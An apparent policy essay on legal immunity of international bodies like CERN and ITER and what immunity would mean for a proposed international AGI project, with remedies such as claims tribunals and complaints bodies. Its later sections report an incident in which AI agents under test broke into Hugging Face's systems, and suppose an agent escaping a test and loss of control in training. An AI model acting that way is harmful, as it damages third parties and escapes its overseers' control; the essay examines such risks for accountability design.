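- **Coercion:** the state knowingly forces the organisation to do something that would otherwise be a breach.
- **Circumvention:** the state gets the organisation to do something that the state itself has promised not to do.
- **Acceptance or reliance:** the state has accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or has led that party to rely on it.

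Under the first two grounds, an act that follows the organisation's rules does not by itself make a member responsible. If the ITER Council voted to refuse the farmer any compensation, the vote alone would not make the members responsible for aiding or directing ITER's breach. Since members mostly influence an organisation by voting, this exception protects most of what they do.

The commission's commentary, which the University of Macerata hosts under the title *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), narrows the gap slightly. A member state is still bound by its own obligations when it acts inside an organisation, and the size of the membership and the nature of the state's involvement will probably decide borderline cases. A state that dominates a body of seven members could find it harder to avoid responsibility than one of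 25 equal voters at CERN.

Circumvention is hard to prove. Suppose a state promises its neighbours not to dump a chemical in a shared river, then gets an organisation that has made no such promise to dump it. The neighbours would have to show that the state caused the dumping and meant to avoid its promise.

The commission had few decisions to build on. For the circumvention exception, the commentary cites *Waite and Kennedy* and two later rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. One of these, *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), concerned two NATO employees' complaint about NATO's procedure for staff disputes. In all three cases, the court accepted that states cannot escape the Human Rights Convention by handing powers to an organisation, but it found no violation. For the reliance exception, the commentary cites an arbitration about Westland Helicopters. The arbitrators held that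 the member states' constant support had given contractors reason to trust the organisation to meet its commitments. Courts seem to have made little use of these exceptions since.

None of them fits the farmer's case well. He could hardly say that the members led him to rely on them when their treaty denies any liability. The articles also require members to help an organisation pay for its breaches, but only as far as its own rules require, and ITER's rules require the members only to consult each other. He also could not hold France responsible as a member, because the member is Euratom.

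### Fusion for Energy

Outsiders have much better legal recourse against Fusion for Energy, the EU body through which Euratom supplies its share of ITER. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2021) gives the body its legal form, a seat in Barcelona and an indicative EUR 5.6 billion from Euratom for 2021–2027. Fusion for Energy must compensate for any damage its staff cause in the course of their duties, and the EU Court of Justice decides disputes about that compensation. The court can also review the body's decisions, including those of its Governing Board. Most other disputes go to national courts under *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, part of the Euratom Treaty.

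Fusion for Energy has its own privileges and immunities, under the same protocol as the EU institutions, but nobody needs a waiver from its board to bring these claims. Its employees come under the EU's staff regulations. The European Parliament decides each year whether to approve how it has used its budget. The EU's Court of Auditors and anti-fraud office, OLAF, can both inspect Fusion for Energy's contractors and subcontractors on site.

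This could help the farmer in some cases. Suppose the tritium escaped through a valve that Fusion for Energy had supplied, and one of its engineers had approved the valve despite a failed pressure test. The farmer could claim his EUR 200,000 in the EU Court of Justice. He would have to prove that the engineer's mistake caused the leak, and Fusion for Energy could reply that ITER also had a duty to check the valve. If instead an ITER operator had opened the wrong valve, the farmer would have no claim against Fusion for Energy.

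The arrangement also weakens the argument that a fusion project needs immunity from damages claims to function. Fusion for Energy handles billions of euros for the same reactor, and EU judges can order it to pay for damage it causes. But its main funder and the court both belong to the EU legal system, so it avoids the problem ITER would face if one member's judges ruled on a body shared with China and Russia.

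### The American contribution

The American equivalent, the US ITER Project Office, is under stronger political than legal control. Both Americans and foreigners can sue the federal government for negligence, but the law excludes claims that arise abroad, so a farmer in Provence could not use it.

Congress, however, can cut off US funding for ITER. It appropriated $199 million for ITER in 2014, and the administration asked for $150 million for the following year. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, threatened to delete the whole amount. At a hearing in April 2014, she told the energy secretary that the money might be better spent elsewhere. The agreement allows members to withdraw only after ten years, so the United States could not yet leave, but Congress could still have refused to pay.

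The Department of Energy also checked the project office's figures. The office estimated that the American share would cost $3.9 billion, while a separate assessment unit in the department estimated up to $6.5 billion, mainly because it allowed more for delays. The department would not release the details of the higher estimate until it had made a decision, according to *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*. Fusion for Energy's supervisors cannot make everything public either, but outsiders can at least challenge its harmful decisions in court.

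### How the members control ITER

ITER's Council, like CERN's, adopts the budget and appoints and can replace the Director-General. ITER also has a Financial Audit Board with one person from each member, none of whom may take instructions from anyone. The board checks whether ITER has spent its money lawfully and managed its finances soundly.

Every two years, the Council must also appoint an independent assessor to examine ITER's management. The assessor can see any records and speak to any employees he considers relevant. No neighbour or supplier has comparable access to ITER's files. But the Council decides what the assessor examines, and both the assessor and the auditors report only to the Council.

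### The 2013 management assessment

William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third of these assessments, which resulted in large changes. ITER (2013) announced in November that the Council had received the results. By then, ITER's estimated cost had tripled to at least EUR 16 billion, its completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and disputes over the design had stopped work on the reactor's foundations, according to Science (2014).

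Madia's team warned that the project "could drift out of control". The team called ITER's leadership weak and wanted a new Director-General sooner than planned, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule. It also found that ITER and the members' domestic agencies worked largely independently, although ITER could succeed only if the agencies succeeded too.

Some of the criticism was about the Council itself. Political considerations often swayed its votes, and it acted only unanimously, although the agreement lets it decide most matters by weighted vote. According to the assessment, as reported in Science, this had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The members had also insisted on sharing out posts by nationality, which made the management top-heavy. A court might have been more willing to blame the Director-General alone, since the members would not have been on trial.

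On 13 February 2014, the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, including changes to its own work, as ITER (2014) announced that day. In March 2015, it appointed Bernard Bigot to replace Osamu Motojima as Director-General and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. In Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, Bigot says he made clear to the Council that experience and skill should come first in hiring, and the Council kept a say only in the choice of his two deputies.

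The assessment evidently mattered, but its influence is easy to overstate. Motojima's term was due to end in June 2015 anyway, only about three months after the Council appointed his successor. A 2011 review had raised many of the same problems with little effect. Bob Iotti, the Council's chairman, said its attitude had changed since then, and Feinstein's threat may have helped to change it.

The reforms also left some problems unsolved. The assessment had recommended that ITER instil a nuclear safety culture, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research. Nine years later, the French regulator criticised ITER for still lacking one in its handling of defective parts.

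The Council restricted the report to a few senior managers and Council members because, Iotti said, outsiders might have seen the project as a major failure. The public learned about the findings mostly because somebody leaked the summary to the *New Yorker*.

### Does council oversight make up for closed courts?

Council oversight protects the people who pay for ITER fairly well. The Council can also do things a court cannot, such as replacing a bad manager before he causes an accident. Neighbours benefit indirectly if ITER becomes safer. But the findings that became public were mainly about cost, schedule and management, and the procedure doesn't let an injured outsider ask for anything. The Council also has a conflict of interest over compensation, because its members would have to pay it.

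The farmer therefore needs a government to take up his claim. Under the 2011 articles, a state can hold an organisation responsible for an injury to one of its nationals, but the articles leave open whether individuals have a right to claim for themselves. A Moroccan farmhand of his who fell ill from the same leak would normally have to turn to Morocco, which has no seat on the ITER Council.

Even with government support, the ITER Agreement's procedure is weak. Article 25 covers only disputes among the parties or between a party and ITER. France is not a party, so it would have to persuade Euratom to act. If talks failed, either side could ask the Council's chair to mediate. The mediation would have to start within 30 days of the request and end within another 60, much faster than any court in this field. But the chair can only recommend a solution, and the dispute goes to arbitration only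 if both sides agree.

France could also put pressure on ITER directly. If ITER's refusal to pay broke international law, the 2011 articles would allow an injured state to suspend some of its obligations towards ITER until ITER paid. The suspension would have to be proportionate and disturb ITER's work as little as possible, and French officials would still have to respect ITER's premises and files. France would be very unlikely to do this over one melon harvest, but it might after an accident that ruined 500 farms.

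A government can also decline to help. The Swiss government refused to press CERN on behalf of the tunnel consortium, and the German courts would not make their government act against the Large Hadron Collider. The farmer's chances may depend more on how many other voters have the same problem than on the strength of his evidence.

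## Which controls on AI developers would an immune international AGI project escape?

Some researchers want governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a joint project modelled partly on CERN or ITER. AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the founders copied CERN's treaties, the project would escape nearly every legal control that private AI developers faced in late 2026, because those controls depend on courts, fines and demands for documents. A treaty like ITER's could keep safety regulation in force, but only if it listed the relevant laws and those laws let a regulator withhold permission.

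### What the proposals say about immunity

Most proposals barely mention immunity. Chatham House, a London policy institute, gives it one sentence in its discussion of a "CERN for AI", listing it among the things that insulate CERN from political pressure. The body it discusses would mainly research AI safety and would work alongside national regulation, not replace it. Even this modest version could cause serious harm, because it would need access to companies' most advanced models. If a model leaked, the company that owned it might lose billions, and could claim compensation only if its access agreement included an arbitration clause.

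In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European project to build general-purpose AI, at a cost of EUR 30–35 billion over the first three years. They reject CERN's legal form because a new treaty would take too long. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, commissioned a comparison of six existing institutions and chose the Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take private money and set its own salaries. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, has this form and started work ten months after it was proposed. The think tank lists seven legal requirements for the project, none of which concerns immunity or compensation for outsiders. But EU judges can order Fusion for Energy, a joint undertaking under a different EU treaty, to pay damages, so the proposed project might be one of the easiest to sue.

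Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, want an AI research centre set up as a treaty organisation, free from direct control by industry, single states or the European Commission. CAIRNE set out the idea in a December 2025 report, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*. Hoos and Irgens probably mean that the Commission should not manage the centre. But the Commission also enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, so making the centre fully independent of the Commission would also free it from its regulator.

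The Commission's own plans are less developed. In March 2026, it was still inviting applications for an expert forum to map European work on the most advanced AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in "frontier AI"* (2026).

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most drastic plan, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, and its members would ban everybody else from training models above a set amount of computing power. It would work in an isolated facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by imprisonment, and could not do similar work elsewhere after they left. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, presents it as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy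 and colleagues do not explain who could take the consortium to court, or who would pay if its systems caused damage.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft of a treaty, presented as work in progress. Nine countries would found the project, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and a proportional share of the votes, and half the computers would be on its territory. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The draft covers profits, voting and intellectual property in some detail but has no clause on immunity, liability or courts.

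The draft lists the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, and waiving immunity is not among them. If a later agreement gave the project immunity and nobody changed the voting rules, the United States alone could decide who may sue it.

Other proposals leave the legal form open or avoid treaty bodies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized economies to pool their computers, researchers and data. They cite CERN, ITER, Airbus and the satellite organisation Intelsat as precedents, although their legal forms are very different. Airbus is a company, so an airline can sue it in an ordinary court. Public AI (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory with public and private partners. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* would leave development to government-regulated companies open to investors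 from many countries. Such companies would normally have no immunity.

### The case for immunity

The best argument for immunity is that it would help protect the model's weights, the numbers a developer gets by training it, from the host country. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a host that copied them would have what all the members had paid for. Suppose the project trained its model in Texas, and a prosecutor got a warrant to copy the servers for a fraud case. If the project's premises were inviolable, the search would be illegal, whatever the prosecutor's real motive.

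Forethought worries that the United States might take over the data centres once AGI exists. It proposes kill switches for the leaders of all the founding members, and wants the project to encrypt the weights and divide them among those members, if technically feasible. Unlike immunity, these measures could work against a government that ignored the law. But immunity would restrain the many officials and judges who obey the law, and would make a seizure an obvious breach of the treaty.

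Tax immunity would matter more for an AGI project than it does for CERN or ITER, because the project might earn large profits that its host country could otherwise tax.

Courts could influence the project more subtly. In 2025, an American judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. A judge in one member state could similarly order an international project to keep records that a judge in another had ordered it to erase. Companies already have to cope with such conflicts, but the conflicts would be worse for a project meant to keep AGI out of any one country's control, particularly if most of the orders came from the host country's judges.

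These arguments support protecting the project from searches, taxes and orders about how to train the model, but they hardly apply to an ordinary claim for damages, as is also the case at CERN and ITER.

### Which controls would disappear?

Under a CERN-type treaty, the project would write its own safety rules and agree on them with its hosts. An ITER-type treaty would also give the project immunity, but would require it to obey certain host-country laws and let the host's regulator inspect it. The table assumes that the treaty binds the country concerned.

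| Control on private developers | CERN-type treaty | ITER-type treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by people they harm | Blocked; the project chooses another procedure | Blocked; the project must compensate, but largely on its own terms |
| US Federal Trade Commission investigation | Blocked | Blocked, because consumer law is not safety law |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Probably unenforceable | Partly effective if the treaty names the EU's AI Act |
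| State audit laws | Blocked unless the project consents | Blocked unless the treaty names them |
| Employees' lawsuits | Replaced by a staff tribunal | Replaced by a staff tribunal |

The exceptions to immunity in the existing treaties would be of little use. They would let a cyclist sue the project over an accident with one of its vans, but they would not let a hospital sue if one of the project's AI agents erased the hospital's records.

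The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers on 30 September 2026, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can sue a company and order it to hand over documents, but it could not enforce such an order against inviolable archives. Without a treaty, the project would depend on the American immunities act of 1945, which also protects archives. Relying on that act would be unwise for a project with half its computers in the United States, because the president can withdraw an organisation's immunities by executive order.

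The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts international organisations only when they cooperate with the EU on policing or justice, which suggests it otherwise applies to them. But the Commission might be unable to enforce it against them, as with CERN and the EU's data protection law.

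The Commission could reply that it never signed the treaty. But it would need national authorities to collect a fine, and the member states that had signed would have promised not to seize the project's property.

To solve this problem, founders who copied ITER's treaty would have to add AI law to its safety clause. They would also need an AI law that, like French nuclear law, makes the project wait for a regulator's permission. The AI Act does not require a developer to get a licence before training a model. It relies mostly on requests for information, orders and fines, and a developer that can refuse to hand over documents or pay fines has much less reason to comply.

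State laws would be even weaker. A law such as Illinois's SB 315, which concerns audits of AI developers, helps outsiders only if the auditor can see the developer's records and the state can punish the developer for refusing access. In the United States, a treaty with the force of domestic law overrides state law, so Illinois could not override the immunity by passing its own law.

Employees would lose access to labour courts and would probably take disputes to the ILOAT or a similar tribunal instead. They might also find it harder to change jobs. California's courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so an unhappy researcher can move to another company. Under MAGIC, there would be no other legal AGI project to join, and the contract would forbid similar work.

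Regulators would still have some influence over the companies around the project. The Centre for Future Generations wants its project to license models to trusted companies, which would serve the customers. The Commission could act against those companies, and so could the FTC if they operated in the United States. The project's development contractor, like contractors at the ITER site, would have no immunity of its own. But under rules like CERN's, the project's documents would be inviolable even on the contractor's servers, so a company could answer a request for training records by saying they belonged to the project.

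Intelsat's history suggests that immunity can also extend to companies. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), COMSAT, a private company set up by the American government, managed the satellite system for its first 15 years. In *Alpha Lyracom v. Comsat* (1991), an American appeals court held that COMSAT was immune from an antitrust lawsuit for what it did as the United States' representative in Intelsat, but not for its ordinary business. A company managing an AGI project might claim similar protection.

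### If an immune project had attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August.

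Suppose the agents had instead belonged to an international project in Geneva, under a treaty modelled on CERN's Protocol, with the United States as a member. Hugging Face has spent USD 5 million on repairs and wants the money back.

Hugging Face has no contract with the project, so it can't start an arbitration. In a New York court, the project would claim immunity for its official activities. Hugging Face could argue that breaking into another company's computers isn't an official activity, but a judge would probably decide that testing agents is, even if the test goes wrong. The project would then have to offer a fair procedure of its own choosing to settle the dispute. If it offered none, Hugging Face would have to persuade the American government to take up the case.

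Hugging Face might also lose if no treaty protected the project in the United States. After *Jam v. IFC*, the project would have the same immunity there as a foreign government. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed the case of a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. American law lets people sue foreign governments over some injuries, but the court held that this applies only if the whole wrong happens in the United States, and someone abroad had planned the attack and sent the spyware. Agents that attacked a company in New York from servers in Geneva would raise the same problem.

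Police would want the agents' logs and interviews with the engineers who ran the test. They could get a warrant to search OpenAI, but they would need the Director-General's consent to search the project. They could still examine Hugging Face's servers, which might show what the agents did there. But the agents' instructions and any warnings the engineers ignored would be in the project's files. An engineer who set up the test would have immunity for this work, and under the ITER rules, a single member could apparently block a waiver of that immunity.

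A regulator's chances would depend more on the treaty. The Commission has clear powers over models on the EU market, but its power over a model still being tested is less certain, even at a private company. The FTC could demand records from OpenAI but could not enforce the same demand against the project. Under an ITER-type treaty that covered AI, an inspector could visit the site and ask for the logs. If the host's law also required permission for risky tests, the regulator could forbid the next one until the project explained what had gone wrong. That would probably protect other online services like Hugging Face better than a fine would.

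The project could also invite METR to investigate, and might well do so because 25 governments would want to know what had happened. But nobody outside the project could require it to allow an investigation or publish the result.

Finally, suppose an engineer warned her manager that the test was not properly isolated from the internet and now wants to tell the authorities. If she worked on safety for a large developer in California, the state's SB 53 would protect her from retaliation for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general. At a CERN-type project, she could use an internal reporting line. If the project dismissed her for going to the authorities, she would have 90 days to complain to the staff tribunal and might wait three years for a judgment.

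MAGIC would treat her even more harshly. A treaty organisation has no prisons, so it would rely on a member state to prosecute her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement. The national courts could then imprison her at the project's request, but the project's immunity would prevent them from hearing her claim against it.

### Where the comparison with CERN and ITER breaks down

CERN and ITER could do less harm than the proposed AGI projects. Even a bad accident at ITER would mostly affect people in southern France, and the French government has a strong interest in helping them. An AI agent could damage computers around the world within hours, and many of the victims would live in countries with no vote in the project. Under Forethought's plan, the nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just enough for a two-thirds majority, so other countries might be unable to block a risky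 release.

Some of the harm might also be irreversible. Hausenloy and colleagues propose their monopoly because they fear that people could lose control of an advanced system while it is still in training. A lawsuit for compensation would then come too late to help. For the worst accidents, immunity from damages claims therefore matters less than the lack of a regulator who can stop a test, though both matter for smaller accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

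Secrecy makes outside checks much harder. CERN has to publish its results, and physicists elsewhere could assess the fears about black holes. Hausenloy and colleagues want to vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries, because a safety technique might also help someone build a more powerful model. This is a reasonable precaution against theft, but if only the project had the evidence of danger, its inviolable archives would keep that evidence from critics as well as spies.

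CERN also sells very little, whereas Forethought argues that people would use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Commercial activity weakens the case for immunity, because the project would either compete with companies that can be sued and fined or have banned them from competing. It could also reduce the project's immunity in countries whose courts distinguish public from commercial acts, although that would help the project's customers more than an outsider whose systems it damaged in a secret test.

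The project might also become more powerful than its host. ITER obeys the French regulator partly because it will need French permits for decades. A small host could threaten to cut off an AGI project's electricity, but it might not dare to if its hospitals, banks and army relied on the project's models. Other states could offer the project a new site, and copying a model to another data centre would be easier than moving CERN's accelerators.

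A very powerful host would cause the opposite problem. In Forethought's plan, the United States would be the largest host and could win most votes alone, and the companies hired to build AGI would probably be American. The American government would therefore hardly need its courts to influence the project. Immunity would block lawsuits by injured Americans more than it would limit the government's control of the model.

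### Would a national project be easier to hold to account?

Supporters of an international project can reply that a government's own AGI project would have immunities and secrets too. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the American military kept the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. If a secret American project damaged a French hospital's computers, the hospital would face American immunity in a French court. In an American court, it would face a rule excluding negligence claims that arise abroad, and the government could refuse to reveal secret evidence.

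This reply is strong for people outside the United States. As a member of an international project, France would have a vote and could demand an explanation. Forethought also argues that several governments would constrain one another and make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. That benefit could easily outweigh losing a right to sue that most foreigners would not have had anyway.

Americans would have less control over an international project than over a national one. A national project would still answer to Congress, which can question its managers and cut off its funding. Voters could replace the government, and employees could take some complaints to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. An international project would answer to a council of governments, each of which could blame the others, and no parliament could summon all of them.

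The reply also assumes that the alternative is a national project. In late 2026, private companies were building the most advanced models, and courts and regulators could hold them to account, though imperfectly. Moving the same work into an immune organisation would remove existing controls. Founders who all belonged to the EU's legal system could avoid much of this loss by choosing a Joint Undertaking, because they already share a court. But the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept that court's judgments on AGI.

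## How could a founding treaty keep immunity and still give people a remedy?

A founding treaty could protect an AGI project's buildings, servers and research decisions and still let outsiders claim compensation. If a Geneva project's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company could have received compensation without getting the project's model weights or a say in its research. It would have needed someone independent to decide whether the project owed it USD 5 million, and a fund or insurer able to pay.

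The founders can therefore choose which protections to grant. *Global Public-Private Partnerships in International Law* (2012) argues against treating an organisation's immunities as "a uniform package deal" regardless of what its work requires. Existing organisations offer several models, although none was designed for AI.

### Binding the project to named laws

If an AGI treaty copied ITER's safety clause and the host's AI law required permits for risky tests, a regulator could hold up a test as the French regulator has held up ITER's welding. The clause would have to cover later changes to the law, because AI rules written in 2026 might be useless by 2030. But the host could then impose new rules on the project whenever it liked. The founders could limit the clause to rules that also apply to private developers, but that would offer little protection if the treaty banned private developers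 from building AGI.

If a project had several sites, its managers could also move a risky test to the country with the most relaxed regulator. This could happen under Forethought's proposal, which would put half the computers in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. A joint inspectorate could prevent such moves. Euratom has long had its own inspectors, who check that nuclear material in its member states does not go missing.

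The project could lose much of its independence, since a host could halt it for political reasons and call it a safety decision. The United States accepted that risk from France for a fusion reactor, but it would probably be less comfortable with a foreign regulator having power over its most advanced AI.

### Letting some claims through

The World Bank's founding articles let people sue it in a member state where it has an office or has issued securities. Its property is safe from seizure until a court gives final judgment, and its member states cannot sue it. The bank had a practical reason to accept lawsuits, because investors are reluctant to lend to a borrower they cannot take to court.

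American judges have read such clauses narrowly. In *Mendaro v. World Bank* (1983), an appeals court dismissed a former employee's discrimination claim, holding that the bank had given up immunity only for lawsuits that help it do its work, such as those by lenders. Courts later applied the same reasoning in *Jam v. IFC*, so the Indian villagers could not rely on the IFC's similar clause. An AGI treaty should therefore specify who may sue.

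The treaty could instead remove immunity for commercial activities, as the 1981 protocol on Inmarsat, the maritime satellite organisation, did. A hospital that bought a faulty model could then sue the project. Hugging Face probably could not, because a safety test is not a sale and Hugging Face bought nothing from the project.

The exception for vehicle accidents in CERN's Protocol is a better model for Hugging Face, since an accident victim doesn't need a contract to sue. The founders could extend the exception to damage caused by the project's AI systems. But a case about an AI agent might depend on how the project trained and contained it, so a judge might need to see research files, which isn't necessary to decide who caused a traffic accident.

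### A claims tribunal with its own fund

The law on oil tanker spills provides a precedent for both insurance and a fund. Under a 1992 convention, shipowners are liable for oil pollution even if they did nothing wrong, and large tankers must carry insurance. Victims can sue the insurer directly. An AGI treaty could get around immunity by allowing the same kind of direct claim, because a private insurer has no immunity.

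If the shipowner's insurance is not enough, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay more, up to a limit. They are intergovernmental organisations financed by companies that receive oil by sea. A fisherman can file a claim himself, and if the fund rejects it, he can sue in the country where the pollution happened. Most claims end in a settlement. The main weakness is the limit. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spanish courts put the damage at more than EUR 1.4 billion, while the insurance and the fund together provided about EUR 172 million.

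The members of an AGI project might prefer a special tribunal to each other's courts. Iran and the United States created one in The Hague in 1981, after their diplomatic relations collapsed. American companies could bring larger claims against Iran directly, and a security account that started with USD 1 billion of Iranian money paid the awards. If those two governments could agree on a tribunal, the founders of a joint project should be able to. But some private claims took about two decades to resolve, so an AGI tribunal would need deadlines and a quicker procedure for small claims.

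Such a tribunal could decide Hugging Face's claim without a vote by the project's council. The project would lose little independence if the tribunal could award only money and could not change a training run. The members would mainly lose control over part of the budget.

The fund would matter more than the insurance at first, because insurers might refuse to cover an AGI project, just as they may refuse to cover ITER for nuclear damage. A fund of USD 10 billion could easily compensate Hugging Face, but if agents did the same damage to 20,000 companies, it could cover only a tenth of each company's losses.

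### Making the members pay

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. The same rule applies to an organisation that has accepted the convention. According to the text on the site of IHRDA, a human rights institute, the organisation and those of its members that are parties to the convention are "jointly and severally liable", so each can be liable for the full amount. A victim's government must first claim from the organisation, and can turn to those members if an agreed or determined sum is still unpaid after six months.

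This rule would allow a claim against an organization's members, which the International Tin Council's creditors did not have. Liability without fault would also help, because Hugging Face would have to prove that the project's agents caused the damage but not that its engineers were negligent.

The convention has rarely been tested. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about CAD 6 million, and the Soviet Union paid CAD 3 million in 1981. The European Space Agency has accepted the convention, but nobody seems to have used its rule on organisations to claim against the agency's members.

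An AGI treaty should not copy the space convention's claims procedure. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* explains that claims go through diplomatic channels and that the convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own nationals. Under the same rules, Hugging Face would need the American government's help, and might have no claim at all if the treaty treated the United States as one of the responsible states. If talks fail, a claims commission can rule, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Victims would do better if they could go straight to a tribunal, with the members liable for whatever the project failed to pay.

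Members with so much at stake would also supervise the project more closely, and might demand a veto over tests and releases. This would reduce the project's independence but could make it safer.

### An independent complaints body

The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993 to investigate complaints that the Bank had harmed people by breaking its own policies. By its 25th anniversary, the panel had received 128 complaints and investigated 36, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. The number of complaints received has since risen to 186, according to Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter in IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

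The IFC has a similar body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which also mediates. CAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 63 cases in 26 countries that year. CAO closed 18 of them, five through agreements between the parties. The IFC adopted 88% of CAO's compliance recommendations in its action plans.

A similar body at an AGI project could read the logs of a failed test and tell Hugging Face what happened. It would need no waiver and would hardly reduce the project's independence, but it could not order the project to pay. Bank Information Center, a campaign group that wants to keep the World Bank's system, says in its *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) that the system "too often fails to deliver remedy". Bradlow and Hunter mention a coal-fired power station in India, where the IFC ignored CAO's findings. The villagers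 in *Jam* had complained to CAO before they went to court.

A dispute in 2026 exposed a more basic weakness. Cambodian borrowers had complained about predatory lending by six lenders that the IFC supported. In 2023, the IFC's managers tried to stop CAO's investigation by arguing that it was outside CAO's mandate, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). They later withdrew the objection, and CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its own environmental and social policy.

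The IFC's board then overruled CAO. IFC (2026) announced in June that the board had found "no policy noncompliance" and approved a management plan to help the 18 complainants, for example by restructuring their loans. CAO's head resigned the next day. In July, the board ordered CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones for now, according to CAO (2026).

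The board may have had a reasonable argument about what the policy covers, and the complainants will get some help, but the board was judging a complaint about its own institution. The council of an AGI project could similarly decide that its safety rules for "deployment" did not cover an agent that escaped during a test.

The World Bank now plans to merge its complaints bodies into one, with a single head who reports to the boards (World Bank, 2026). Bradlow and Hunter had recommended a three-member panel for investigations, because three people can resist pressure better than one. Under either design, the board would still make the final decision. An AGI treaty could instead let only an outside arbitrator overturn a finding, and let the complainant take an upheld finding to the claims tribunal.

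Somebody also has to check that the project keeps its promises. The World Bank's Inspection Panel can verify the bank's action plans only in complex or risky cases and with the board's approval, according to Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*. The Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports that the panel first recommended verification in fiscal year 2025, for a project in Togo.

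Two campaigners, Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson, argue in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that development banks would have no legitimate claim to immunity without such bodies. American courts do not make immunity depend on this condition, as the Haiti cholera case showed. But a new treaty could provide that the project loses its immunity from a claim if its council blocks the complaints procedure.

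### Who decides on a waiver?

The European Union lets its Court of Justice decide some questions about the EU's immunity. Nobody may seize EU property without the court's permission. The court has also dealt with requests for documents and witnesses. In the *Zwartveld* case of 1990, a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing industry asked the European Commission for inspection reports, and the Commission refused. The court ordered the Commission to hand over the documents and let its officials testify, unless it could convince the court that it had compelling reasons not to.

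An AGI treaty could let a small panel of judges from outside the project decide when to release records or waive immunity. Police investigating the attack on Hugging Face could ask the panel for the agents' logs or for a waiver of an engineer's immunity. The panel could refuse if disclosure would reveal a dangerous technique, but no member government could block the request on its own to protect its engineers.

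The EU's members already share a court, but an AGI project with wider membership would have to create one. The project's members would argue about who appoints the judges, and some might refuse to let outsiders decide when secrecy is necessary.

### Protecting the staff

The United Nations Dispute Tribunal, which began work in 2009, avoids some of the weaknesses of the ILOAT. It can hear witnesses, normally holds a hearing in disciplinary cases, and can suspend some decisions while management reviews them. A UN office also gives staff free legal help. But the UN can usually choose to pay compensation instead of giving someone their job back.

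The UN also protects employees who report misconduct to outsiders, but only in narrow circumstances. The report must be necessary to prevent serious harm, such as a threat to public health, and the internal route must usually have failed or be unsafe. An employee may have to wait six months for an answer before she can say the internal route has failed, which is far too slow for an engineer who thinks an AI test planned for next week is dangerous.

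An AGI treaty should let a staff member report directly to named inspectors with security clearance, and should exempt such reports from any criminal penalty for disclosure. This would reduce the project's independence very little. The main weakness is that managers can retaliate in ways that are hard to prove, such as leaving her out of interesting work.

### Doing without treaty immunity

Some international laboratories have no general immunity. The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, which France and Germany founded in 1967 and Britain later joined, is a company under French law and operates a research reactor under ordinary French nuclear regulation. European XFEL, which operates an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company with shareholders from several countries. Its founding states signed a convention in 2009, but people can still sue the company in the German courts.

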